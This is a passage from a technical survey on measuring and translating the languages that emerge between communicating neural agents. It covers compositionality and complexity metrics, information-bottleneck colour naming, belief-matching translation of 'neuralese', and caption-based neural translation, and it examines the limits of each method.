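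A positive TopSim is not evidence of communication. Lazaridou and colleagues found that untrained agents, which succeeded no more often than chance, already used somewhat similar messages for similar objects, much as the untrained message layers did in the matrix games. TRE has a comparable weakness, since many of the languages with the lowest error in Andreas's experiments belonged to agents that did badly, such as senders that used the same message for everything.

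Recent papers still rely on TopSim, sometimes for claims it can't support. In *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations*, Elberg, del Rio and colleagues (2025) report higher scores as evidence that their training method makes languages more compositional, which is a claim about the languages' form. Vanderplaetse and colleagues take a high score to mean that messages are based on the attributes of the images, which is reasonable if the distance between images reflects those attributes. *Cognitively-Inspired Emergent Communication via Knowledge Graphs for Assisting the Visually Impaired* (2025) states that a higher TopSim lets blind people infer spatial layout more accurately, but the calculation only compares two lists of distances and involves no human listener.

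None of these scores can provide a translation either. If the sender and receiver of language A swapped symbols 1 and 2 throughout, 1 would mean blue and 2 would mean red, but every distance and every mutual information value would stay the same. TopSim, posdis and bosdis would still be 1, and TRE would still be 0.

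## Measuring how complex the language is

TopSim and the related measures describe how messages are put together, but not how much a language conveys or how long a full description of it would be. Researchers use "complexity" for both of those properties, and also for how varied the messages are. A language can score high on one of these three and low on another.

### Variety, information and rules

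The variety of the messages is their entropy, which an investigator can estimate from a log alone. It sets a ceiling on what the messages convey, because

H(message) = I(object; message) + H(message | object),

and the last term, the variety that remains once the object is known, is never negative. In the photograph game, one sender design used only two symbols, so each message carried at most 1 bit. Naming 463 equally common kinds of object takes 8.9 bits. The entropy is therefore enough to show that the symbols were not names for the kinds.

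High entropy proves much less. If the sender of language A adds a 5 or a 6 at random to the end of every message, the entropy rises from 2 bits to 3, but the mutual information stays at 2.

A and B each have four equally common messages, so each scores 2 bits on both measures. Only the length of the rule that maps objects to messages can distinguish them, and that length depends on the notation used to write the rule.

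There are 24 ways to assign the four messages to the four objects. In 8 of them, including A, one position gives the colour and the other gives the shape. B is among the remaining 16. If the notation has words for colour and shape, a rule can use 1 bit to state which group a language belongs to, then 3 bits to pick one of the 8 or 4 bits to pick one of the 16. A therefore takes 4 bits and B takes 5. If the notation instead has words for shape and for the property "red circle or blue square", but none for colour, then B is one of the 8 languages that use one position for each property, and A is not. B then takes 4 bits and A takes 5.

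| Measure | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the messages | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Mutual information with the object | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Rule, with words for colour and shape | 4 bits | 5 bits |
| Rule, with words for shape and "red circle or blue square" | 5 bits | 4 bits |

The notation matters less for larger languages. Two attributes with 31 values each, as in the experiment by Kharitonov and Baroni, give 961 objects. A language with one symbol per attribute takes about 225 bits to record which symbol stands for which value, while an arbitrary assignment of 961 messages takes about 8,100 bits. Few reasonable notations would make the arbitrary assignment shorter to describe. Kharitonov and Baroni's sum-and-difference language also has a short rule if the notation includes addition.

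### A ratio for compositionality

Kolmogorov complexity is the standard way to define description length without choosing a special notation. K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x, and K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y. Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes these lengths by at most a constant, but for four objects that constant would be much larger than the one-bit difference between A and B.

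Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, use this idea to define how compositional a language is. Let Z be a list of the things described and W the list of messages about them. Then

C = K(Z) / K(Z|W) = K(Z) / [ K(f) + K(Z|W, f) ],

where f is the rule that turns messages into meanings, and K(Z|W, f) is the cost of correcting its mistakes. The score is high if the meanings take many bits to list but a short rule recovers them from the messages. It is 1 if the messages are no help. Listing four objects takes 4 × log₂ 4 = 8 bits, so with words for colour and shape, A scores 8/4 = 2 and B scores 8/5 = 1.6. With the other notation, the scores are reversed.

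The theory also explains why arbitrary languages score badly. If each whole message has its own unrelated meaning, f has to be a table of all possible messages, which grows exponentially with message length. If each word contributes separately, f needs only one entry per word. The definition does not specify how the words combine, whereas tree reconstruction error requires the investigator to choose a composition function.

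No program can calculate K for every input. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a million bits. That short program would then describe the string in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction. In practice, researchers use compression, which can show that a short description exists but not that it is the shortest.

Elmoznino and colleagues use prequential coding. A neural network predicts each object from its message after training on all the earlier message-object pairs. Encoding an object takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the network gave it, and the total over all objects estimates K(Z|W). If the language follows a rule that the network can learn, the later objects take very few bits.

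The researchers applied this to agents in a referential game, with five seeds per condition. Agents trained in the usual way scored 1, the lowest possible. Agents that were periodically reset and retrained on their predecessors' messages scored higher, in line with their TopSim. The method cannot establish Elmoznino and colleagues' conclusion that the first group's mapping was entirely arbitrary, because prequential coding can overestimate K(Z|W). A score of 1 means only that the network found no regularity it could use. With a network like the receivers that generalised badly from the sum-and-difference language, the method would score that language as almost arbitrary, although one line of arithmetic describes it.

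The same team compared image captions in English with machine translations into French, Spanish, German and Japanese, using vectors from a multilingual model as the meanings. The languages had similar code lengths. TopSim was close to zero for most of them and −0.2 for Japanese, which is hard to reconcile with how well people communicate in Japanese. The comparison is only relative, because the researchers did not estimate K(Z) and assumed it was the same for all five languages.

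### The trade-off between simplicity and accuracy

A language that makes more distinctions can have higher mutual information, but it is harder for the agents to learn and use. The information bottleneck is a theory of how to balance mutual information against this difficulty. Suppose the objects are four shades: crimson, scarlet, navy and royal blue. The sender is slightly unsure which shade it sees, so its impression gives a probability of ¾ to the right shade and ¼ to the similar one. Complexity is the mutual information between the sender's impression and its word, and accuracy is the mutual information between the shade and the word.

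| Naming system | Complexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One word for both reds, one for both blues | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| One word for crimson and navy, one for scarlet and royal blue | 1 bit | 0.19 bits |
| A separate word for each shade | 2 bits | 1.19 bits |

The first two systems are equally complex, but grouping similar shades conveys far more. Separate words for all four shades double the complexity and add only 0.19 bits of accuracy. The theory looks for the system that minimises

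complexity − β × accuracy,

where β is the value of a bit of accuracy. Of the systems in the table, separate words are the best choice only if β is above about 5.3. Each value of β has its own best system, and together these systems form a curve that marks the highest possible accuracy for any given complexity.

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, found that the colour words of human languages come close to this limit. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, tested whether the same is true of the words artificial agents develop. The sender saw one of 330 colour chips and sent one word from a vocabulary of 1,024. The receiver then had to pick that chip from a pair. The researchers varied how different the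 two chips had to be, and analysed 60 training runs in which the agents were right at least 95% of the time.

The agents' naming systems were about as close to the limit as those of 108 human languages. They were also simple, with a complexity between 0.84 and 2.8 bits. A separate word for every chip would have taken 8.4 bits. About seven equally common words can carry 2.8 bits if the sender uses them consistently.

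This simplicity made the agents somewhat less accurate. When the researchers built artificial naming systems by grouping similar colours, the simplest that allowed perfect play had a complexity of 5.39 bits in the hardest version of the game and 3.12 in the easiest. The most successful agents in those versions used systems of 2.50 and 2.24 bits, and were right 95.5% and 98.8% of the time. No agents settled on two words, even in a version where two would have been enough, and the researchers can't explain why.

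The channel itself seems to keep the languages simple. When agents could exchange more continuous signals during training, their naming systems became more complex, and with the most continuous signals the systems also fell clearly short of the limit. In *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication*, Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues (2020) also found a near-optimal trade-off, using a different game in which the receiver had to reconstruct the colour from the word alone.

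An investigator can use these measurements to estimate the size of the dictionary. Like TopSim, they cannot help fill it in, because they stay the same if two words swap meanings.

### Matching the complexity of human words

Tucker, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication*, built the trade-off into training. Their agents maximise

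λ_U × utility − λ_I × reconstruction error − λ_C × complexity,

where utility is success at the task, the reconstruction error measures how badly a decoder recovers the sender's input from the message, and the three weights λ are set by the researchers.

The most useful words for a task can differ from the most informative ones. Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, give the example of a passenger who has two words to help an inattentive driver keep the car straight. The best words for this task are "straight" and "veering". Words that divide the full circle into halves, such as "left" and "right", would convey the angle of the wheel most accurately and be more useful for other tasks.

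In the 2022 experiments, the sender turned each input into a point in a continuous space, added some random noise, and sent the nearest of a fixed set of learned vectors. The agents played a colour game with the same 330 chips. The researchers gradually raised the penalty for complexity, which led the agents through a range of increasingly simple naming systems. They compared each human language with the most similar of these systems, on a scale where lower values mean a closer match.

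| Training | Difference from human systems | Shortfall from the theoretical limit |
|---|---|---|
| All three pressures | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| All three pressures, with unrelated symbols in place of vectors | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Utility only | 0.42 | 0.11 |

The similarity to human systems evidently came from the training pressures, since agents with ordinary symbols matched just as well. Raising the weight on complexity produced many different systems, while agents trained for utility alone converged on a narrow range. Part of the gap between 0.16 and 0.42 may therefore exist simply because each human language had more candidates to match. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier, 2023), agents that both communicated and learned from earlier generations also developed efficient, human-like systems. Neither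 process did so as clearly on its own.

The 2025 paper extends the method to 25,000 photographs, each with about 36 names from English speakers. The researchers trained agents on photographs covering a fifth of the 442 most common names and varied the weight on informativeness. For 100 photographs at a time, they measured the distances between the agents' vectors and the distances between standard vectors for the photographs' English names. They then correlated the two sets of distances to measure how closely the agents' vectors matched English. The correlation was near zero when the messages were vague, rose until they were as informative as the English names, and then fell.

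The researchers also fitted a linear map between the two sets of vectors, so that a simulated English speaker could play the game with a trained receiver. Accuracy improved as the agents' language became more informative, but largely levelled off once the language was as informative as English. *Generalization and Translatability in Emergent Communication via Informational Constraints* reports the same threshold for complexity. Levy and colleagues also found that greater semantic diversity in the game made languages easier to translate.

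A language that works better for the agents may be worse for a human reader. Agents that could combine four vectors in a message identified unfamiliar kinds of photograph among 32 candidates about 60% of the time, more than three times as often as agents with ordinary symbols. But their language was less like English. An investigator studying trained agents cannot change their training, but can measure how informative their messages are and choose English words that are about as specific. For example, if a message fits all birds equally well, "duck" is too specific a translation.

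### Frequent meanings and short messages

In human languages, frequent words tend to be short, a pattern known as Zipf's law of abbreviation. According to *Compression and the origins of Zipf's law of abbreviation* (2015), the law holds in every language tested and follows from minimising the average length of a message. If a common meaning has a longer message than a rare one, swapping the two reduces the average.

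Agents are under no such pressure unless someone adds it. *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2019) reports the experiment mentioned earlier, in which the most frequent inputs got the longest messages. The sender had to identify one of 1,000 inputs. The most common input came up 13% of the time, and the rarest came up a thousandth as often. Messages could have up to 30 symbols. With an alphabet of 40 symbols, including the one that ends a message, an optimal code never needs more than three symbols per message. Yet in runs where the agents got more than 99% of the inputs right, messages were generally long, and those for the most frequent inputs reached the 30-symbol limit.

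To find the cause, the researchers examined untrained networks, in which senders chose symbols at random and had no preference for long messages. The researchers attribute the pattern to the receivers, which can tell longer messages apart more easily. Since senders were not penalised for length, training favoured long messages. When the researchers added a penalty for length, the languages began to follow Zipf's law. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024), a review, reports that later simulations also reproduced the law by giving agents biases modelled on how people produce and understand speech.

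The law is therefore a poor test for meaning. Random typing also produces it, because short strings are the most likely to come up first, leaving longer ones for later inputs. Chaabouni and colleagues found the same with untrained senders when every input had to have a different message and common inputs tended to get theirs first. Their trained senders broke the law even though they communicated almost perfectly.

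### Regularity without context

Compressibility is no better as a test for meaning. Suppose the agents who speak language A replace 13, 14, 23 and 24 with 00, 01, 10 and 11. If the objects come up independently and equally often, the log now looks like a series of coin tosses, and on average no program can compress it, yet the receiver still identifies every object. A sender that always repeats one message produces a log that compresses to almost nothing, but the messages tell the receiver nothing about the object.

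A more refined measure might look for intricate structure, which lies somewhere between repetition and noise. Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, point out that Kolmogorov complexity mixes structure with randomness, and that a random string scores highest. They separate the two by describing a string in two parts: a model that captures its patterns, and whatever detail is left over. They then measure how much new structure appears when two pieces of a string are joined:

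C(a, b → x) = K(model of x | model of a, model of b).

If the same long sequence occurs once in each piece, for example, it becomes a reusable pattern only when the pieces are together.

The researchers used an approximation of this measure to evolve strings of 128 symbols from an alphabet of 8, rewarding new structure at five scales, from pairs of four-symbol pieces up to the whole string. The resulting strings contained repeated patterns built from smaller repeated patterns, much as sentences contain phrases and phrases contain words. An investigator who found them in a log could easily mistake them for a language, but nobody had used them to communicate and they did not describe anything.

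An investigator who knows from another source how often each situation arises can match messages to situations by frequency, but only where the frequencies differ enough. In the game with 1,000 inputs, the most common input comes up twice as often as the next, so its message would be easy to spot if the sender were consistent. The two rarest inputs differ in frequency by only 0.1%, so an investigator would need a log of more than ten billion messages to tell them apart.

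## Translating by matching beliefs

One way to translate agents' messages into English is to record what people say in the same situations, then pair each message with the phrase people use most often in the situations where agents send it. This goes wrong when people and agents choose to communicate different things. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) gives the example of two cars that must cross an intersection without seeing each other. One driver might report exact coordinates at every step, while another only announces entering and leaving the intersection. Andreas and colleagues' slides about the paper use the example of a difficult mathematical formula. If most people respond to it with "not sure" and the agent sends its equivalent of "yes", a translator that relies on co-occurrence will treat the two as synonyms.

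"Translating Neuralese" uses the term "neuralese" for the vectors of numbers that trained agents exchange. It proposes that a neuralese message and an English phrase mean the same thing if they give a listener the same belief about the sender's situation.

### From a message to a belief

Let s be the sender's situation, c what the listener can see, and m the message. Before the message arrives, the listener gives each situation the probability p(s | c). If the message depends only on the sender's situation, the probability of s and m together is p(m | s) p(s | c). It is also p(s | m, c) p(m | c). Setting the two equal and dividing by p(m | c) gives Bayes' rule, and with it the belief β:

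β(m, c) = p(s | m, c) = p(m | s) p(s | c) / Σₛ′ p(m | s′) p(s′ | c).

For example, suppose English speakers name an object's colour half the time and its shape the other half, whatever else is on display. The listener sees a red circle and a red square, which are equally likely to be the target. After hearing "red", the listener should give the red circle a probability of (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½. If the other object is a blue circle instead, the probability is (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1. The same word can therefore produce different beliefs in different contexts.

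The formula works for vectors as well as words, because it needs only the probability that a sender produces the message in each situation. It also captures private meanings. In the Hanabi example, the agents gave the hint "red" when they wanted a partner to play the newest card. If they give this hint mostly when that card is playable, the belief after "red" will assign a high probability to the card being playable, which isn't part of the dictionary definition of "red".

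### Comparing two beliefs

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a belief Q is from a belief P:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σₛ P(s) log [ P(s) / Q(s) ].

D(P ‖ Q) is 0 if P and Q are identical and grows as they differ more. *On the Optimality of Vagueness* (2020) explains it in terms of surprisal, −log p, which is high for events someone thought unlikely. If P gives the true probabilities, D(P ‖ Q) is how much more surprised someone with belief Q will be, on average, than someone with belief P.

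The table compares message 13 in language A, which always means a red circle, with the English word "red". The listener sees the red circle and one distractor.

| Distractor | Probability of red circle after 13 | Probability of red circle after "red" | Divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue circle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue square | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red square | 1 | ½ | ln 2 = 0.69 |

If the three distractors are equally common, the average divergence is 0.23 nats. "Circle" gets the same average, and "red circle" would get 0 if people said it.

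KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order of the two beliefs matters. Suppose an agent's message means only "red" and the proposed translation is "red circle". With a red circle and a red square on display, the message fits both but the translation rules out the square, so one term is ½ log (½ / 0), which is infinite. A translation that is too vague increases the divergence by a limited amount, but one that excludes something the agent's message left open can increase it far more.

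*Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) uses the same divergence to measure how much information a single signal carries, by comparing beliefs before and after the signal. With all four objects on display, 13 raises the probability of the red circle from ¼ to 1, so it carries ln 4 nats, or 2 bits. The average over all messages is the mutual information. Translation needs a different comparison, because 14 also carries 2 bits but means something else.

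### Searching for the best phrase

To score a phrase w as a translation of m, Andreas and colleagues average the divergence over situations and contexts:

q(m, w) = Σ p(s, c | m, w) × D( β(m, c) ‖ β(w, c) ).

The weight p(s, c | m, w) is high where the agent would probably send m and a person would probably say w. The translation of m is the phrase with the lowest score. Translating from English works the same way in reverse.

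Most games have too many situations to add up, so the program samples them.

1. Train one network to predict the agent's messages from its situation, and another to predict people's phrases from recorded games. These supply p(m | s) and p(w | s).
2. Draw a situation s and a listener's view c at random from the game.
3. Draw some alternative situations that are also possible given c, as distractors.
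4. Calculate p(m | s) for the true situation and each alternative, then divide by the total to get the belief after m. Do the same for w.
5. Calculate the divergence between the two beliefs.
6. Repeat for many draws and take the weighted average.
7. Score every phrase in the list this way and choose the lowest.

Suppose an agent sends message m with probability 0.6 in the true situation, and 0.3 and 0.1 in two alternatives. People say phrase w in the same situations with probabilities 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. Dividing each set by its total gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the divergence is 0, even though people use w only a tenth as often as the agent uses m. Translation by co-occurrence would favor a more common phrase, however little it conveys.

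Ignoring frequency helps when people play in several ways. Andreas and colleagues prove that if the human strategies share no phrases, and only one has phrases that match the agent's messages perfectly, the method will translate every message into that strategy's phrases. In the driving game, some people might give absolute positions and others relative ones. An agent that gives absolute positions would then have its messages translated into the first group's phrases, even if that group were small.

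### When belief and action call for different translations

An alternative is to define a message's meaning by what it makes the listener do. The two definitions can require opposite translations, as Andreas and colleagues show with a game about three shapes. One language has a name for each shape, and the other has only the words "few" and "many", which describe the number of sides. The listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" according to the shape's size, and doesn't need to identify the shape. The game uses the following shapes.

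| Shape | First language | Second language | Correct lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape with few sides | its own name | few | large |
| Hexagon | hexagon | many | large |
| Another shape with many sides | its own name | many | small |

A translator that preserves belief must turn "hexagon" into "many". The listener then gives the hexagon a probability of ½, and the divergence is 0.69 nats. "Few" would rule out the hexagon, so its divergence is infinite. But a listener who hears "many" has no way to choose between the levers, while "few" will certainly lead the listener to pull "large", the correct lever. A translator that preserves action must therefore use the false description "few".

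Andreas and colleagues chose to match beliefs because they wanted people to understand what the agents represent as well as work with them. If cooperation were the only aim, the false translation would be better. An investigator should normally match beliefs too, since a translation that produces the right action can still give a person the wrong idea of what the agent observed.

Action is still useful evidence when an investigator knows little about the sender's situation. *Generalizing Emergent Communication* (2020) interprets messages by what receivers did next in a task that involved going to an object. This was straightforward when the sender could send a new message at every step. None of the 495 messages ever made the receiver turn left, and its responses were nearly optimal for an agent that never turned left. With 64 steps between messages, there were so many possible paths that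 the researchers could describe only the receiver's overall habits. After the most common message, "bbbbbbb", the receiver tended to drive into a wall and turn left repeatedly, which took it round the edge of the room.

*Reinforced Natural Language Interfaces via Entropy Decomposition* (2021) measures effects on action more finely, by calculating the KL divergence between the listener's action probabilities before and after each word. The researchers used this to reward a speaker for words that influence the listener, but an investigator could also use it to find the word in a message that changes the receiver's plans. No test of listening can rely on a correlation between messages and actions alone, and *Signals that make a difference* argues for a causal measure instead.

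### What a good score guarantees

Preserving belief also limits how much reward the listener can lose. Andreas and colleagues consider a game with one message and one action, where rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the listener always takes the action with the highest expected reward. If every translation has a score of at most D, they state that

reward with translation ≥ reward with a shared language − √(2D).

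The proof uses the total variation distance δ, the largest difference between the probabilities that two beliefs give to any event.

- Pinsker's inequality states that a KL divergence is at least 2δ². Since an average of squares is never less than the square of the average, the average δ is at most √(D/2).
- With rewards between 0 and 1, replacing one belief with the other changes the expected reward of any given action by at most δ.
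- Let a be the action the listener would take after the original message, and a′ the action after the translation. According to the translated belief, a′ is at least as good as a. According to the original belief, a may be up to δ better than it looks and a′ up to δ worse, so the listener loses at most 2δ.
- On average, this comes to at most 2 × √(D/2) = √(2D).

The guarantee is weak unless the translation is very good. It limits the fall in reward to 0.1 only if D is at most 0.005 nats. At 0.5 nats, √(2D) reaches 1, which is the whole range of the reward, and no translation can lose more than that. "Many" for "hexagon", at 0.69 nats, is beyond that point. The real loss can be much smaller than the limit. Translating 13 as "red" has a D of 0.23, which gives a limit of 0.68. But the listener has to guess only when the distractor is the red square, and half of those guesses are wrong, so the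 loss is 1/6, or about 0.17.

The proof also has a gap. The score gives weight only to situations where the agent might send m *and* a person might say w, but the reward depends on every situation where the agent sends m. Suppose the listener always sees either the two red objects or the two blue ones, and the agent sends 3 for circles. People have a word that works like the first symbol of language B, which means "red circle or blue square". The message and the word overlap only for the red circle, where they produce the same belief, so the score is a perfect 0. But when the agent describes a blue circle, the listener picks the blue square. The reward for this message therefore drops from 1 to ½, although the formula allows no loss.

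The guarantee does hold if D is the average divergence over all contexts in which the agent sends the message. Andreas and colleagues describe the score roughly this way in their text, as covering contexts where the agent's message is likely. An investigator who wants the guarantee should calculate that average using natural logarithms, because the limit of √(2D) is stated for D in nats.

### Colours, birds and cars

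Andreas and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. Two were referential games with one distractor. One game used colours and the other used photographs of birds. The agents exchanged vectors of 64 numbers, with random noise added to the channel. The English descriptions came from existing collections. The translator could choose from single words for the colours and the 50 most common two-word phrases for the birds.

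In the third task, two cars had to reach their goals on an 8 × 8 grid without colliding, and neither could see the other. The researchers recorded 382 games between pairs of online workers, who could send messages of one to three words. They kept 100 games for testing and let the translator choose from the messages that people had sent more than three times.

*Translating Neuralese* measured understanding by giving a listener a translated message and two possible situations, and having it choose the one the message came from. In the referential games, this was the same as playing the game. When the translation was into English, the listener was a "model human", a simple program trained on people's descriptions that scores how well a phrase fits each situation, ignoring word order. The table gives the paper's figures for how often the listener chose correctly. The direct method in the table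 translates by co-occurrence.

| Speaker and listener | Colours | Birds | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent to agent, no translation | 100% | 95% | 85% |
| Person to model human, no translation | 83% | 77% | 77% |
| Agent to model human, random translation | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Agent to model human, direct | 72% | 57% | 45% |
| Agent to model human, belief matching | 86% | 75% | 57% |
| Person to agent, random translation | 50% | 50% | 50% |
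| Person to agent, direct | 70% | 55% | 45% |
| Person to agent, belief matching | 73% | 60% | 61% |

Belief matching did best in every comparison. With colours, the model human understood translated neuralese slightly better than people's own descriptions. Andreas and colleagues suggest that the agents had found a more effective way than people to describe colours, and that translation preserved it. With birds, translated messages worked almost as well as human ones.

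In the driving game, the model human identified the agent's situation only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The direct method scored 45%, which may be no different from guessing, as the paper gives no margins of error. Messages are a poor guide to the situation in this game even without translation, but the 57% is still only about a quarter of the way from guessing to the 77% for human messages.

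A second test measured how well an agent could drive with a human partner. The partner was a recording that replayed a person's moves and messages from an earlier game, and the agent received translations of the messages. Since the recording couldn't react, this tested only translation from English to neuralese.

| Partners and translation | Average reward | Goals completed |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents with a shared language | 1.93 | 71% |
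| Agent and recording, random translation | 1.35 | 64% |
| Agent and recording, direct | 1.49 | 67% |
| Agent and recording, belief matching | 1.54 | 67% |

Belief matching closed about a third of the gap in reward between random translation and a shared language, and the direct method closed about a quarter. The two methods differed by only 0.05 in reward and had the same completion rate. The theoretical guarantee doesn't cover this game, which has many steps and rewards above 1.

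The best phrases for one bird message were "large bird", "black wings" and "black crown", and for another they were "small brown", "light brown" and "dark brown". Andreas and colleagues infer that the agents distinguished birds by coarse features such as size and colour. For one colour message, the list began "olive", "puke", "pea". A list is more informative than the single best phrase, because what the phrases have in common is more likely to be part of the message's meaning.

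### How far to trust the model human

No people guessed situations from the translated messages in these tests. Andreas and colleagues justify the model human by reporting that it matched people's judgements 83% of the time for colours, 77% for birds and 77% for driving. The 77% match leaves a lot of room for error in the driving result. If the model and real people also agreed on 77% of translated messages, people could have been right anywhere from 34% of the time, if the model was right in every disagreement, to 80%, if it was wrong in every one.

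The three agreement figures are also identical to the model's accuracy on human messages. They may therefore measure how often the model worked out what a human speaker meant rather than how often it gave the same answer as a human listener.

The test may also favour belief matching. The method chooses phrases using a model of how people speak, and the model human learned from the same kind of data. Any mistake that both make, such as treating a rare word as more precise than it is, would go unnoticed and could raise the score. Testing the translations on people would solve this problem, and choosing between two colours or two birds would take them little time.

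### What the method needs

The translator chooses one phrase from a fixed list and cannot combine phrases, so if a message conveys both "large bird" and "black wings", the translation leaves one out. It also picks the phrase with the lowest (best) score even when no phrase fits well. An investigator should therefore report the score with the translation, and treat a message as untranslated if its best phrase scores badly.

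The method also assumes that the investigator knows how often each situation arises. If red circles were nine times as common as red squares, a listener who heard "red" would give the circle a probability of 0.9. With those two candidates on display, the divergence from 13 would be ln (1/0.9) = 0.11 nats instead of 0.69, and "red" would look like an excellent translation. The investigator can look up the true frequencies in a simulated game, but would have to estimate them for agents operating in the real world.

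People also have to play the same game as the agents, or at least describe the same situations. This was easy enough with colours and cars, but it may be impossible when agents observe things people can't perceive or do tasks that people don't. Some other methods avoid this requirement. In *Emergent Translation* (2017), two agents with different languages learn to translate by playing a referential game with each other, and unsupervised neural machine translation (UNMT) needs only a separate body of text in each language.

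The hardest limit to overcome is that agents may sort their inputs into groups that no human phrase describes, and more data will not help with this. *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* shows that such groups can be quite arbitrary when the receiver only has to tell a target from distractors. It also proves that when the receiver has to reconstruct the input, the best protocols group similar inputs together, provided the receiver is flexible enough and the sender is capable of such a protocol. An investigator can therefore expect better translations for agents that learned to reconstruct, as long as people would consider the same inputs similar.

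Finally, the method can fail on messages about the past. The driving agents had a memory, but the network that predicted their messages used only their current situation. Andreas and colleagues made this simplification to avoid a further round of sampling. If an agent reported something it had seen three steps earlier, the network would model the message as partly random, and the translation would be vague or wrong. Including past observations in s would fix this, but it would require sampling many more situations.

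### Later uses of beliefs and listeners

In January 2026, Vanderplaetse and colleagues wrote that researchers had still not extensively studied how to interpret agents' messages. Several later projects have used models of beliefs or listeners, often to train agents rather than to translate their messages.

Tucker and colleagues define how informative a language is by the KL divergence between the sender's belief and the belief the listener reconstructs from the message, which is why their training objective includes a reconstruction error. If both beliefs are bell curves of the same width, the divergence is proportional to the squared distance between their centres, which a network can easily learn to reduce. Agents trained this way have an incentive to share beliefs even when the task doesn't require it.

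Their method fixes the balance between informativeness and complexity during training, as *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (2026) points out. In that paper, the sender instead adjusts its messages to each new case after training. This makes translation harder because the probabilities p(m | s) that a translator learned from the sender's earlier messages may no longer be correct.

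A listener model can also become misleading if it learns alongside the agents. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) compares a listener trained together with the speaker to one that learns from a speaker of human-like captions and then stays fixed. The researchers expected the fixed listener to be less prone to language drift, in which words gradually lose their ordinary meanings. A listener that drifts with the speaker will still understand messages that people would misread, so anyone who uses a model human to check translations should keep it fixed.

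If an investigator already knows the correct description of each message, a network can learn to translate directly. *Neural Babel* trained one on about 1.4 million examples to turn vectors of 12 numbers into three-word rules drawn from a vocabulary of 13 words. On new examples, it got 64% of the words right but only 38% of the complete rules. Such scores can understate the quality of a translation, since "red and square" and "square and red" differ in two of three words but describe the same objects. A comparison of beliefs would count them as equivalent. LatentQA, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes, also uses examples with known answers to learn to read language-model activations.

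*The role of pragmatic mechanisms in referential communication and categorization*, published in May 2026, models how context and usefulness affect both single exchanges and the development of a language. Averaging divergences over contexts can hide such effects, so an investigator should also look at the divergences for each context. For example, "red" may be a perfect translation of a message when the distractor is blue, but the same message may need another translation when the distractor is red.

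The belief formula assumes an ideal listener, who knows exactly how the sender uses each message. Rita and colleagues show how far a real receiver can fall short of this ideal. They split the agents' training loss into one part that depends only on how ambiguous the messages are and another that depends on the receiver's shortfall. Belief matching depends only on what the messages convey, so it can produce a fluent translation of messages that the receiver ignores. In the matrix games, it might well have translated the symbols as "I am about to choose action 1", although the other agent almost completely ignored them.

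## Translating with neural machine translation

Belief matching can only select from a list of phrases that people have already used. A neural translator generates a sentence word by word, so it can combine "large bird" with "black wings" and attempt to translate messages whose meaning no recorded phrase expresses. But a network trained on English tends to produce fluent English whether or not the message supports it.

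### Learning from captions

The simplest way to train such a translator is with parallel data, which pairs each agent message with a human sentence about the same thing. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer*, got their pairs from MS-COCO, a collection of photographs with human-written captions. They trained agents on 50,000 of the photographs without the captions. The trained senders then described another 50,000, and a network learned to turn each message into the caption of the same photograph.

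The translations served only to rate the languages. The network made just two passes through the data, so that a language closer to English would get a higher score. The score, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest series of words that a translation shares with the caption in the same order. The paper prints sample messages beside the human captions rather than the network's translations. Among these, two messages about planes begin with symbol 2340, and several about indoor scenes begin with 1777 at least twice in a row. But a message about a plane and a truck beside a building also begins with 1777.

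A translator trained on captions learns what people write about the pictures that prompt a message, which may not be what the message conveys. Suppose a sender uses one message for every picture with a large green area in the lower half, and 60% of those pictures show grazing animals. The network's best translation will be something like "animals grazing in a field", because caption writers have little reason to mention green areas. It will also score well, since the test captions describe the same kind of picture. Agents that could play the photograph game with random noise were probably relying on shallow properties of this sort, so this mistake could happen in practice. Sending the receiver the message and having it choose between an empty green field and some animals on sand would expose the mistake.

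### Rating a language by what a model learns from it

Yao and colleagues also rated languages without translating them. In their method, corpus transfer, a language model trains first on agents' messages and then on a small amount of text in a human language. Training first on two million symbols of agents' messages lowered the model's perplexity by 24.6% on average across ten human languages. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next word; a model with a perplexity of 200 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 200 equally likely words.

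Translation scores predicted this benefit fairly well. Their correlation with performance was 0.76 for Romanian and 0.83 for Hebrew, compared with 0.67 and 0.74 for the agents' accuracy, and almost zero for TopSim. These figures cover 200 versions of the languages, saved at ten stages in each of only 20 training runs. Some of the correlation may exist because translation scores and performance both rise early in training.

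To find out what the model gained from the messages, the researchers changed what it trained on first.

| First training text | Perplexity, Romanian | Perplexity, Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| Trained agents' messages | 198 | 375 |
| The same messages, with the symbols in each one shuffled | 211 | 383 |
| Messages from agents trained on random vectors | 245 | 489 |
| None | 265 | 446 |
| Messages from an untrained sender | 313 | 575 |

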